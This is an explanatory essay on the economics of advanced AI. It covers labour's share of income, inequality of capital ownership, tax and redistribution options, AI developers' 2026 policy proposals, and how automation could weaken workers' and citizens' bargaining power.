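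Trammell argues that standard growth models tend to miss the possibility that workers keep a high share of income even when they aren't needed to build machines, because the models treat consumer goods and machines as a single kind of output. If a model separates the two, machines can build all the machines while human singers and nurses remain scarce.

### Why Trammell expects the share to fall anyway

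Beaches, historical artefacts, private flight paths and patented products would also be scarce, and people could spend on them instead of on goods and services made by people. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent. Spending on contests such as wars, lawsuits and advertising could also keep growing, because each side wants more than its rival however much both already have.

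Time also limits demand for goods and services made by people. Suppose an evening of machine-made entertainment is worth $100 to someone and a play with human actors is worth $60. That person would not go to the play even if it were free, because it would use up the evening. Trammell thinks many passengers already prefer driverless taxis, and that in the long run most people would not ride with a human driver at any price.

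Trammell's most important argument concerns new goods. Inventions keep raising the amount of satisfaction that machine goods can provide, which the table above caps at 10 units. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who expects people to tire of more horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend nearly all their money on songs. People today spend almost nothing on songs by comparison, largely because inventors came up with cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace.

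The same happens to individual products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent today. Its maker could choose how much to sell, but rival firms invented other drinks.

A version of his formula shows how much depends on this. Let N be the ceiling on what machine goods can provide:

satisfaction = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose K and N are both 10 and L is 1, so human-made goods get 9 percent of spending. If K rises to 100 and the ceiling N stays at 10, the human share rises to 99 percent. If inventions raise N to 100 as well, the human share falls to 1 percent. The result depends on whether AI invents new goods that people want as quickly as it increases production of existing ones.

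Hubmer's work supports both Imas and Trammell. Richer people favour labour-intensive goods, and Americans have become richer, yet the labour share has fallen because technology has created more and more uses for capital.

Imas responds that billionaires today still buy handmade clothes, art and food prepared by people. In a reply under Imas's essay, Trammell objects that today's rich can buy only what already exists. He argues that someone who studied how a rich person in medieval England spent money could not have predicted how an American on an ordinary income spends it now.

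Trammell has the stronger argument in this exchange about the labour share in the very long run, but his historical evidence is weaker on care and teaching. Spending on these services has grown enormously as countries have become richer, which he attributes to machines being unable to do the work. He is probably right, but no machine has ever been able to raise a child, so nobody knows how many parents would use one.

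### What people pay for a human maker

Several research teams have tested whether people pay more for things they know a person made, and early results suggested that they would. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, found that people judged art more harshly when a label said AI had made it, even if AI had only helped a human artist. Participants valued art with an AI label 62 percent lower than art with a human label, according to a Columbia Business School summary. But what people say an artwork is worth may differ from what they would pay.

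*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) measured how readers rated a story and what they would give up to finish it. The study gave 654 American adults the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers learned that AI had written it, and the other half believed that Brown had. Midway through, the researchers asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending. Those who knew AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower but offered almost exactly as much time and money, with average money offers differing by only 0.2 cents. About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even among them the label had no significant effect on offers. A label might matter more when people are choosing what to start reading,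 since these readers were already halfway through.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games with 1,025 American participants. Some redesigned simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, while another AI redesigned the same games alone from a single prompt. Buyers then offered real money to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the original. In the first study, they offered 47 cents on average for games designed by AI and 37 cents for games designed by people. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs, but their games still earned less than the AI's.

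The labels made no measurable difference to how much more buyers offered for the AI's games. Across the studies, that premium was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed the games and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer had no effect either.

This is the most direct test of Imas's idea so far, and the result goes against it, but the test is narrow. An AI agent wrote the code for the human-designed games too, so buyers were choosing between AI with and without a person directing it. A one-minute game also offers no rarity and no contact with its maker, which are what Imas expects people to pay for.

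The evidence on music is more mixed. In a 2024 experiment, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners liked AI-generated songs more than human-made ones. When they learned that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and offered less money for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect, and in an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, AI labels did not lower ratings.

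Evidence from actual markets also points both ways. Fortune (2026) describes sales on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, between June 2025 and May 2026. AI generated one in six of the uploaded models, but these made up only 2.6 percent of sales and one dollar in every 90 of revenue, so the average AI sale brought in less than half as much as the average sale overall. Buyers may have found the AI models less useful, so the figures don't show whether they prefer human work for its own sake. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of another marketplace for creative goods, in which Goldberg and Lam concluded that AI products substitute for human ones.

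A planned experiment should give a better test of physical goods. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes auctions in which about 1,068 people will bid real money for art prints and mugs with haiku on them, knowing whether a person or an AI created each work. The researchers expect lower bids for the AI items, although an earlier laboratory study by Lane, Pickard and Walker found consumers indifferent.

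So far, people's spending shows a weaker preference for human work than they report. These results all come from games, stories, music and images. The premium for human work could be larger in care, teaching and hospitality, which employ far more people and where the buyer meets the worker. It could also shrink as people get used to machines that are patient and always available. In a June 2026 interview, Imas said that economists have no data on consumers' elasticities of demand, so nobody knows which row of the spending table is most accurate.

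### Who would buy, and who would be paid

The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, raised a different problem, that money would drain out of the human economy because people buy from machines but machines don't buy from people. As long as people own the machines, the owners receive that money, and workers' income depends on whether the owners spend it on human-made goods or on building more machines. Suppose the economy reinvests 80 percent of its income and machines build all the new machines. Even if consumers spent 99 percent of the rest on human-made goods, workers would receive only about 20 percent of national income.

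Competition for status might not help workers much. Rich people can compete for status by hiring a large staff, but also by owning a rocket company or ranking higher among the world's richest people. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among those who prefer to compete by investing. In theory, just two such people could push labour's share of income towards zero.

The money that reaches workers could go to very few of them. A singer can sell one recording to a billion listeners, while a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Suppose human-made goods get 20 percent of all spending, but the top 1 percent of makers receive 90 percent of that. The other 99 percent would share 2 percent of all spending. The labour share would look healthy even though most people earned very little relative to the size of the economy. Imas's relational sector avoids this outcome only if most of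 its jobs require the worker to be present.

Imas argues that most workers wouldn't need artistic talent ("You don't need to be Picasso"). They would only have to make a customer feel that someone made the product for them, though they would still have to find out whether customers agree. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, amateurs expected their games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups were wrong, and they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's ideas. People who overestimate the demand for their work may train for jobs that don't exist. More than 80 percent of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and work that people enjoy tends to attract many applicants, which holds down pay.

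Human-made services need customers who can afford them, often nearby. Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for the change. He worries more about developing countries that depend on exporting standard goods, because AI could take over that production without making their people rich enough to hire one another.

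## Who would own the income from AI

National income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of firms, land, compute and other assets, and few people own much of these. In the United States, the richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households own. The next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the poorer half holds 1 percent. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite these figures and argue that full automation would make ownership more and more unequal unless governments intervened.

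### Why inequality has limited itself

Their title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over generations until wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes break it up. Rich families save a larger share of their income than poor ones. They also earn higher returns, because they can afford better advisers and have a wider choice of investments.

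Trammell and Patel think that capital's need for labour has limited this process. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, and workers' labour gains value when hammers are plentiful. Suppose capital earns 35 of every 100 units of income and workers earn 65. Investors then double the stock of capital while the workforce stays the same.

| | Before | After, elasticity of 0.5 | After, elasticity of 2 |
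|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 121.2 | 131.1 |
| Capital owners' income | 35 | 25.7 | 56.7 |
| Workers' income | 65 | 95.5 | 74.4 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, doubling the number of machines cuts their owners' income by 27 percent and raises workers' pay by 47 percent. Each investor still gains by saving more, so they all do, and workers benefit. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

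Advanced AI would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. At an elasticity of 2, capital owners' income rises by 62 percent and workers' by 14 percent. If machines can do everything, the return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates, and no market force limits the owners' gains.

### How unequal incomes could become

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's assets earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

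Trammell and Patel expect a figure higher than 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house does not help make chips, robots or energy. Company shares would gain most, and about 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022.

The gap would then keep widening. Suppose capital returns 20 percent a year and two families start out equally rich, but one reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half. Their wealth grows by 18 and 10 percent a year, so after 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the second. Today a family that has spent its savings can rebuild them by working, and a founder with a good idea can overtake an heir. Neither route would offer much hope if wages were tiny compared with investment income and existing investors' AI systems were starting the new companies.

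Small investors might also miss the best returns. The share of American corporate capital in private firms, which most people can't invest in, rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, especially those who saved most.

### Would the fortunes last?

Large fortunes have often shrunk. Arnott and Bernstein (2015) argue against Piketty that wealthy families spend their money, give it away, pay taxes on it, invest it badly and divide it among their children. *How Long do Wealth Shocks Persist?* (Clark and Cummins, 2025) tests the effect of dividing wealth among children, using English families from 1700 to 2024. Before 1880, rich couples did not plan how many children they had, so family size was close to random. Children with many siblings died less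 wealthy, but the effect on their descendants disappeared within three generations.

These families lived in a world where an heir with a small inheritance could earn a good living, so the result may not hold once wages stop mattering much. Dividing fortunes among heirs would still slow concentration. Suppose a fortune grows by 18 percent a year while the economy grows by 15 percent. The fortune's share of the economy slightly more than doubles in 30 years. If the owner then leaves it to two children, each gets about the share the parent started with, and if there are three, each gets less. Concentration would therefore depend on how far the returns of the rich exceed growth, and on how long people keep their money. Trammell and Patel expect trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital to become more common, and very long lives would have a similar effect.

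Falling returns could also halt the process. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, notes that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. Investors keep adding machines only if the return covers wear, obsolescence and the reward savers want for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year because better hardware keeps replacing it, and savers might want another 3 percent. Each dollar of machines would then have to produce at least 33 cents a year, however many machines there already were.

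By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, that requires a machine worker to cost less than about $130,000, and they estimate a cost of $15,000. The objection is therefore strong if machine workers stay expensive or once land and energy run short, and weak otherwise.

Inequality could also become extreme even if the capital share stayed below 100 percent. If it rose to 80 percent and all capital were distributed as stocks are among Americans today, the richest tenth would receive about three-quarters of national income from capital alone.

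### Which owners would profit

The owners of capital would also compete with one another for the income. Suppose an AI can use $5 of compute to do a job worth $100 to a customer. A developer with no rivals can charge almost $100. If another company sells an equally good model, or releases one that anyone can run, the price falls towards $5. The customer keeps the other $95, unless it is a firm whose competitors force it to pass the saving on in lower prices.

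This assumes there are enough chips. If there are too few for all the $100 jobs, customers bid up the price of compute, and chip owners collect the money the model developer loses. In his June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel said that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. He attributes this to smarter models, which make an hour of compute more valuable.

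High rents encourage firms to build more chip factories, which lower the rents again. The most lasting profits should go to whoever owns the things others find hardest to copy or expand, such as sites with cheap energy, a manufacturing process nobody else has mastered, or a model that stays ahead of its rivals.

Past inventions mostly enriched people other than their developers. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, where most of the gains went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains could now carry cheaply. But the developers of a new technology tend to earn more from it than the average firm does.

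Competition and open models would stop a developer from charging far above its costs, but they would not restore the labour share. Competition removes only the profits above the ordinary return on capital, and when machines do all the work, that ordinary return is most of national income. Low prices help people only in proportion to what they have to spend, so someone with no wages or assets gains nothing from them without a transfer.

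### How much redistribution would workers need?

Workers' total income stays at least as high if output grows enough to make up for the fall in the labour share. If the share halves, output has to double. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues meets this condition almost exactly. The table starts from a labour share of 60 percent and shows, for a wider range of cases, the share of the new national income that a government would have to transfer to workers to keep their total income at its old level.

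| Labour share after AI | Output up 10% | Output up 50% | Output doubles | Output grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 24.5% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| 0% | 54.5% | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The most expensive case is one in which AI replaces many people without making the economy much richer. When Tabarrok extended the three scenarios to ten years, only the modest one required a transfer to workers as a group. Trammell thinks the expensive case is unlikely, because AI that can take over whole professions should also make output grow fast, unless it costs almost as much as the people it replaces.

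Imas worries more about slow losses. Telephone operators lost their work to machines gradually between 1920 and 1940, and many ended up in worse-paid jobs. A sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would count as a national emergency and bring a quick government response, but a slow decline in pay might not.

The totals also hide large differences between workers. Restoring the pay of cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of national output, which Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented. Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. He argues that a retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse, because a young person can choose nursing instead. This helps little by 2030, however. He also points out that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of output in 2020, and Britain's one-off compensation to slave owners after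 abolition roughly 5 percent. Both were temporary and smaller than 9 percent, so they show that governments can pay out large sums quickly, but not that they could do so every year.

The rule sets a low standard. If output grew tenfold and workers' income stayed the same, they could still buy as much of most things, but they would be much poorer than neighbours who owned shares. They would also have to compete with those neighbours for land and anything else in fixed supply.

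### What governments could tax

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from work and consumption, as Mint's *How to share the AI windfall* explains. A 30 percent tax on all wages brings in 18 percent of national income when wages make up 60 percent of it, 13.5 percent when they make up 45 percent, and 3 percent when they make up 10 percent. If AI reduced the wage share, revenue would fall relative to national income while more people needed help.

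Moving taxes from wages to consumption would help workers even if total revenue stayed the same. Workers pay all of a wage tax but only part of a consumption tax, because owners spend money too. Tabarrok assumes that workers' share of consumption matches their share of income in the long run. If that share is 45 percent, each dollar moved saves workers a dollar of wage tax and costs them 45 cents of consumption tax, a gain of 55 cents. The gain would be smaller while owners were reinvesting heavily. If workers still earned 45 percent of income and spent all of it, while owners spent half of theirs, workers would do 62 percent of the spending and gain 38 cents.

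Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, which takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes, because they want economic power as well as income to stay widely spread. They accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving when machines do all the work, but it would let ownership keep concentrating.

This tax would slow growth, because in an economy with Y = A K the growth rate depends on saving. If A is 1 and the economy is growing by 20 percent a year, a tax that reduced saving from 25 to 20 percent of output would lower growth to 15 percent. After 20 years, the economy would be less than half as large as without the tax.

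Owners could also move their capital abroad. Existing factories are hard to move, but owners can build new ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. At a 5 percent return, the investor needs about a decade of new investment to have twice as much capital in the other country as in the one that raised its tax. At a 100 percent return, it takes less than a year. Full automation would make moving easier still, because robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce.

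Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would have to be global. A country that refused to join could attract so much capital that it outgrew the others, which would make it hard to punish. They hope AI might help governments monitor and enforce an agreement, but call that hope tenuous.

Economic Forces raises a problem with taxing capital that a global agreement would not solve. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5 percent after tax. If a tax takes half of the return, firms build only machines that earn at least 10 percent. Workers then have fewer tools, and their wages fall.

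The two arguments apply to different periods. While wages are still a large part of income, a capital tax could hurt the people it is meant to help, and a consumption tax looks better. Once wages are a small part, the main drawback of a capital tax is slower growth. By then, though, capital would be easier to move, so governments that waited might find the tax harder to collect.

Some taxes do less damage but raise less. Nobody can move land abroad, but landowners would abandon their land if the tax exceeded the rent. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of income, so if wages fell to nothing, taxing away all of those earnings would not replace people's old income until the economy had grown twelvefold. Trammell and Patel think that taxing large inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing living owners, since about half of what people leave is money they had expected to spend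 themselves.

A tax on compute would reach AI income directly, but it would slow automation and drive data centres to other countries. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes a way around these problems in a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to limit compute and trade permits to use it. Because permits would be scarce, governments could collect much of the gain that would otherwise go to private owners. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, an issue of a newsletter on AI economics, reports that the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 in this scenario. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that figure, and doubts that permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state.

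### Ways of paying it out

A basic income gives everyone the same payment. A negative income tax reduces the payment as earnings rise. With a floor of $15,000 and a reduction of 50 cents per dollar earned, someone who earns nothing receives $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $10,000, and someone who earns $30,000 receives nothing. A basic income of $15,000 with a 50 percent tax on those earnings would leave each person with the same total income as the negative income tax does, so the choice between the two is mostly about administration and politics.

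Imas likes the negative income tax because it creates a floor under incomes as soon as it becomes law. But he worries about people depending on a government cheque, because a new government could abolish either scheme.

*Universal Basic Income?*, a newsletter from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues that a basic income would cut the link between what people do and what others will pay for, so that far too many would become novelists and musicians. This is a serious problem today, but it would be a much smaller one in an economy that no longer needed most people's work.

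Governments could hand out assets instead. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares and receives the returns, and these property rights are harder to take away than a benefit. But the returns take years to build up, and somebody has to choose the shares. Patel asks what would happen if the government bought shares in Anthropic and an unknown robotics company ended up with the profits. A public wealth fund, which invests on behalf of all citizens, has the same problem. Buying shares in a very broad range of companies reduces this problem, but the public may not be able to invest in many of the fastest-growing firms. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for those firms to list on the stock market, or harder for them to stay private.

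A government could also give each citizen some of the country's compute, to use or rent out. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute rises only as technology improves, so a fixed amount per person would fall further behind as total compute grew. A fixed percentage of all compute would keep pace, provided that citizens also had a claim on the chips that replaced old ones.

### What the AI developers propose

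OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published ideas for sharing the gains from AI in 2026. All three have an interest in the outcome, because they benefit from policies that reduce public opposition to AI and lose from taxes on their profits.

In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the firms that use AI. It also recommended higher taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the fund's money would come from. He argues that the taxes would reduce investment in research and start-ups, and that governments with $1.48 trillion of pension debt should not manage more capital.

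Anthropic set out its Economic Policy Framework in June in Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), and summarised it in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework covers only the United States and ties each measure to the level of unemployment:

- At about 5 percent, the government would expand capital accounts that people can draw on when they change careers, and let them hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer training grants and wage insurance.
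- At about 10 percent, it would pay larger and longer unemployment benefits, and might encourage firms to replace workers more gradually.
- At unprecedented levels, it would replace lost income for much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a public wealth fund. Taxes would shift towards consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

Anthropic says it is willing to help fund these measures and has committed $200 million to policy research and $150 million to a fellowship programme. The government would still pay almost all of the cost. Windfall Trust notes that Anthropic could show it was serious by giving the public some of its shares when it lists on the stock market, but that Anthropic has not promised to do so. Capital accounts that held AI shares would also create new buyers for the shares of companies like Anthropic. Anthropic would also support slowing AI development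 if the rule applied to every firm, which would protect it from losing ground to rivals.

Windfall Trust's best criticism is that unemployment is a late trigger. Firms tend to stop hiring before they lay people off, and some people who can't find work stop looking and are no longer counted as unemployed. The American payroll data fit this, since the shortfall among young workers in jobs exposed to AI came from less hiring. Anthropic does also advise governments to watch wages, workforce participation and the labour share.

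*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and democratic power, how well they would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible they are. Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute published it in July. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, Imas as its director of AGI economics.

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper of the same title, assesses 24 policies with an automated multi-agent system. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments would regret least. An automated assessment can compare many options consistently, but it is not evidence of how a policy would work in practice. Google would also pay far more than many other firms under a tax on compute or corporate profits, so who pays for the negative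 income tax matters as much to Google's owners as the scheme itself.

One clear advantage of the negative income tax over Anthropic's tiers is that, once in force, it would help people who moved into worse-paid jobs, as the telephone operators did, whatever the unemployment rate. But Anthropic's capital accounts would spread ownership, which a negative income tax would leave unchanged.

Economists outside the companies have made some similar suggestions. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine four scenarios for the federal budget. According to Windfall Trust, they favour policies that would be worthwhile in all four, including government purchases of shares and a limited programme to help displaced workers.

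### Countries without an AI industry

All these schemes assume that a government can tax the owners. A country whose citizens own few AI companies, chips or data centres could lose wages while the profits went abroad. If a foreign AI took over the work of the country's call centres, local customers might gain from lower prices, but the workers would lose their pay and the government would lose the tax on that pay.

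Such countries would also lose their best way of growing richer. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest, because they had many workers who became much more productive once they got modern equipment. A country with a tenth of another's income per person catches up in about 80 years if it grows 5 percent a year and the other grows 2 percent. If machines do the work, having many workers no longer attracts investment. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with, so a country with a tenth of another's income would stay at about a tenth.

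Natural resources would help some countries, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But resources couldn't close the gap for poor countries as a group, because they earn only about 5 percent of world income. Foreigners also own much of them, including about half of South Africa's. If a foreign firm built a robot factory in a poor country, it would add to local output, but most of the income would go to the firm's owners.

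A country in this position can still tax what its residents spend on AI services, since a consumption tax applies where the customer lives. It can invest public savings in foreign AI firms that accept outside investors. It can also run open models, which would save it the developer's profit margin but not the cost of compute. Larger transfers would have to come from the countries where the owners live. Anthropic hopes that the principles of its framework will apply worldwide, but the measures cover one country. Trammell and Patel regard redistribution between countries as even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

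## Human bargaining power when labour is no longer needed

Taxes on capital, public wealth funds and basic incomes need someone with the power to make the owners of the machines pay. Workers have had some of that power because employers and governments lose something when people stop working. Economists study this power by asking what each side would have without a deal.

### A small bargaining example

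Suppose a technician and a firm together earn $100 an hour. Without a deal, the technician could earn $30 elsewhere and the firm would earn nothing from the job, so a deal makes them $70 better off in total. In the standard solution to this bargaining problem, which John Nash published in 1950, two otherwise equal parties split that gain in half. The technician gets $30 plus $35, or $65 an hour.

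Now suppose an AI can do the same job for $60 of compute. The firm can make $40 without the technician, so a deal adds only $30 and the technician's wage falls to $45. With equal bargaining strength, the wage is always halfway between two numbers:

wage = (next-best wage + cost of the replacement) / 2

| Cost of an AI that does the job | Technician's next-best wage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No such AI | $30 | Wage of $65 |
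| $60 | $30 | Wage of $45 |
| $40 | $30 | Wage of $35 |
| $20 | $30 | The AI does the job and the technician leaves |
| $20 | $10 | Wage of $15 |

The technician is just as productive in every row. In the second and third rows the firm never uses the AI, because the threat of using it is enough. Statistics on automation would miss this loss.

The technician would lose much less if rival firms were offering $95. The danger to workers is greatest when every employer gets the same AI at once, because the next-best wage then falls too, as in the last row. The gain may also be split unequally, with more than half going to the side that can wait longer or commit more firmly. A firm with a working AI can usually wait longer than a person with rent to pay.

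### What people can withhold together

A union gives its members bargaining power by making failed talks worse for the firm. A firm can replace one technician, but it may have to close if a thousand leave together. AI weakens a strike by keeping the firm running without the strikers.

Weak links could preserve this leverage for longer than the labour share suggests. Suppose people's tasks earn only 10 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. By the earlier weak-link formula, a strike that removed nine-tenths of human work would cut output by 47 percent, and one that removed all of it would stop production. But only people who do the essential tasks have this leverage. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves that if a buyer can get the same input from several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would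 have without a deal. A few hundred chip engineers might therefore win large concessions by refusing to work, while office workers could not. Employers would then have a strong reason to automate the engineers' work next.

People also matter to governments as a tax base. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a year of schooling that raises a pupil's lifetime pay by $50,000. With a 30 percent tax, it collects $15,000 and gains $5,000. If AI cuts the pay rise to $10,000, it collects $3,000 and loses $7,000. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in Saudi Arabia, the government would have much less financial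 reason to keep its people healthy and skilled.

Rulers also need soldiers and police to obey them, because troops who refuse to fire on a crowd can end a government. Drago and Laine cite research on how weapons shaped ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors dominated, but iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Autonomous drones and automated surveillance could reverse this by reducing the number of people who have to agree to an order. This could happen before AI takes over most jobs, since a government can automate policing before other work.

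**Consumer spending** gives people leverage over firms only while people have money. Firms can also sell to other firms, to governments and to the rich. If workers' households accounted for 2 percent of all spending, a complete boycott by them would cost firms 2 percent of their sales. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers, with mines, power companies and data centres buying from one another.

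**Votes** don't depend on work or wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI even if AI-run companies accumulate resources. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, finds that parties are starting to interpret AI's effects on work in very different political terms. But an election matters only if the loser leaves office and officials carry out the winner's laws. The power of votes therefore depends on whatever makes powerful people accept the result.

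### Why rulers share power

The best-known economic theory of why elites share power comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who developed it from 2000 onwards. In their model, a rich elite rules and the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, such as during a slump. The elite could offer money, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of continued redistribution believable, because they can then set taxes themselves. The elite can also choose repression if it is cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century.

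Automation gives people more reason to rebel, but it may also make rebellion hopeless. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. A revolution would destroy 30 and give workers the remaining 70, so the elite has to offer them at least 10 more to prevent one. If AI cut workers' income to 10, the elite would have to offer at least 60 more. But if AI also improved surveillance so much that only one revolt in ten succeeded, and failed rebels got nothing, a revolt would be worth 7 on average. That is less than the 10 workers already had, so the elite would not need to offer anything.

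*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) gives a full model of this choice. Workers decide whether to join a revolt without knowing how strong the government is, and the revolt succeeds if enough of them join. Automation raises capital's share of income and makes a successful revolt more likely. Each firm ignores this effect, so firms automate more than capital owners as a group would like.

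The government in the model acts for the owners. It can limit automation, pay for public services that workers would lose by rebelling, or repress the workers. Repression costs a fixed share of national output, while the cost of buying workers off with public services grows with automation. As capital accumulates, the government therefore tends to switch from redistribution to repression. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually prefer a coup.

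In the model's long run, a government that redistributes ends up taxing about half of all income, so the owners keep less than half after allowing for the remaining risk of revolt. If repression leaves a 5 percent risk of revolt, the owners prefer it to redistribution unless it costs more than about 47 percent of national output. AI that made policing cheaper would make repression more attractive to them.

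This result depends on the strong assumptions that the government cares only about capital owners, that workers can exert pressure only by threatening revolt, and that this threat is not so weak that redistribution could remove it completely. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is very low, the government may prefer to limit automation and leave workers some wages. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the cost of repression.

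The historical evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their work to machines, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners during the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Some rulers blocked the machines instead, as when Elizabeth I of England rejected William Lee's knitting machine because she thought it would ruin her poorer subjects.

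### Evidence from oil states

Governments that live on oil revenue are the closest existing case of rulers who don't need their people's work. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also links it to violent conflict breaking out in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

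Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reach the opposite conclusion about democracy. They find no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they come to depend more on oil and minerals. Many earlier studies instead compared countries with one another, such as Kuwait with Denmark. Those countries differ in many ways besides oil, and some of the differences may explain both their economies and their politics. Andersen and Ross, in their reply to the version published in 2011, note that its data cover 1800 to 2006.

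The long period strengthens the test by giving each country time to change. But it also includes decades when oil could hardly have made rulers in many producing countries independent of taxpayers, because foreign companies kept much of the revenue until the 1970s. On balance, the claim that oil helps dictators survive looks better supported than the claim that it destroys democracies. This matters for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States, an established democracy.

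Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear being overthrown, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

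### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine extend the comparison to AI. Their argument has five main steps.

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can remove them from power.
2. AI that works better and more cheaply than people removes the taxes and profits.
3. Governments and companies then earn their money from AI, and from the land, energy and chips it uses.
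4. A government or company that keeps spending on people anyway falls behind rivals that don't.
5. Surveillance and autonomous weapons make revolt much less of a threat.

They conclude that ordinary people would end up depending on charity from the powerful. They expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

The first step leaves out that governments also act on beliefs about what people deserve, and that voters often support spending that brings in no revenue. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are slow to change, but argue that incentives override them in the long run. Farming societies, for example, almost always became hierarchical, and industrial ones needed educated workers and freer markets.

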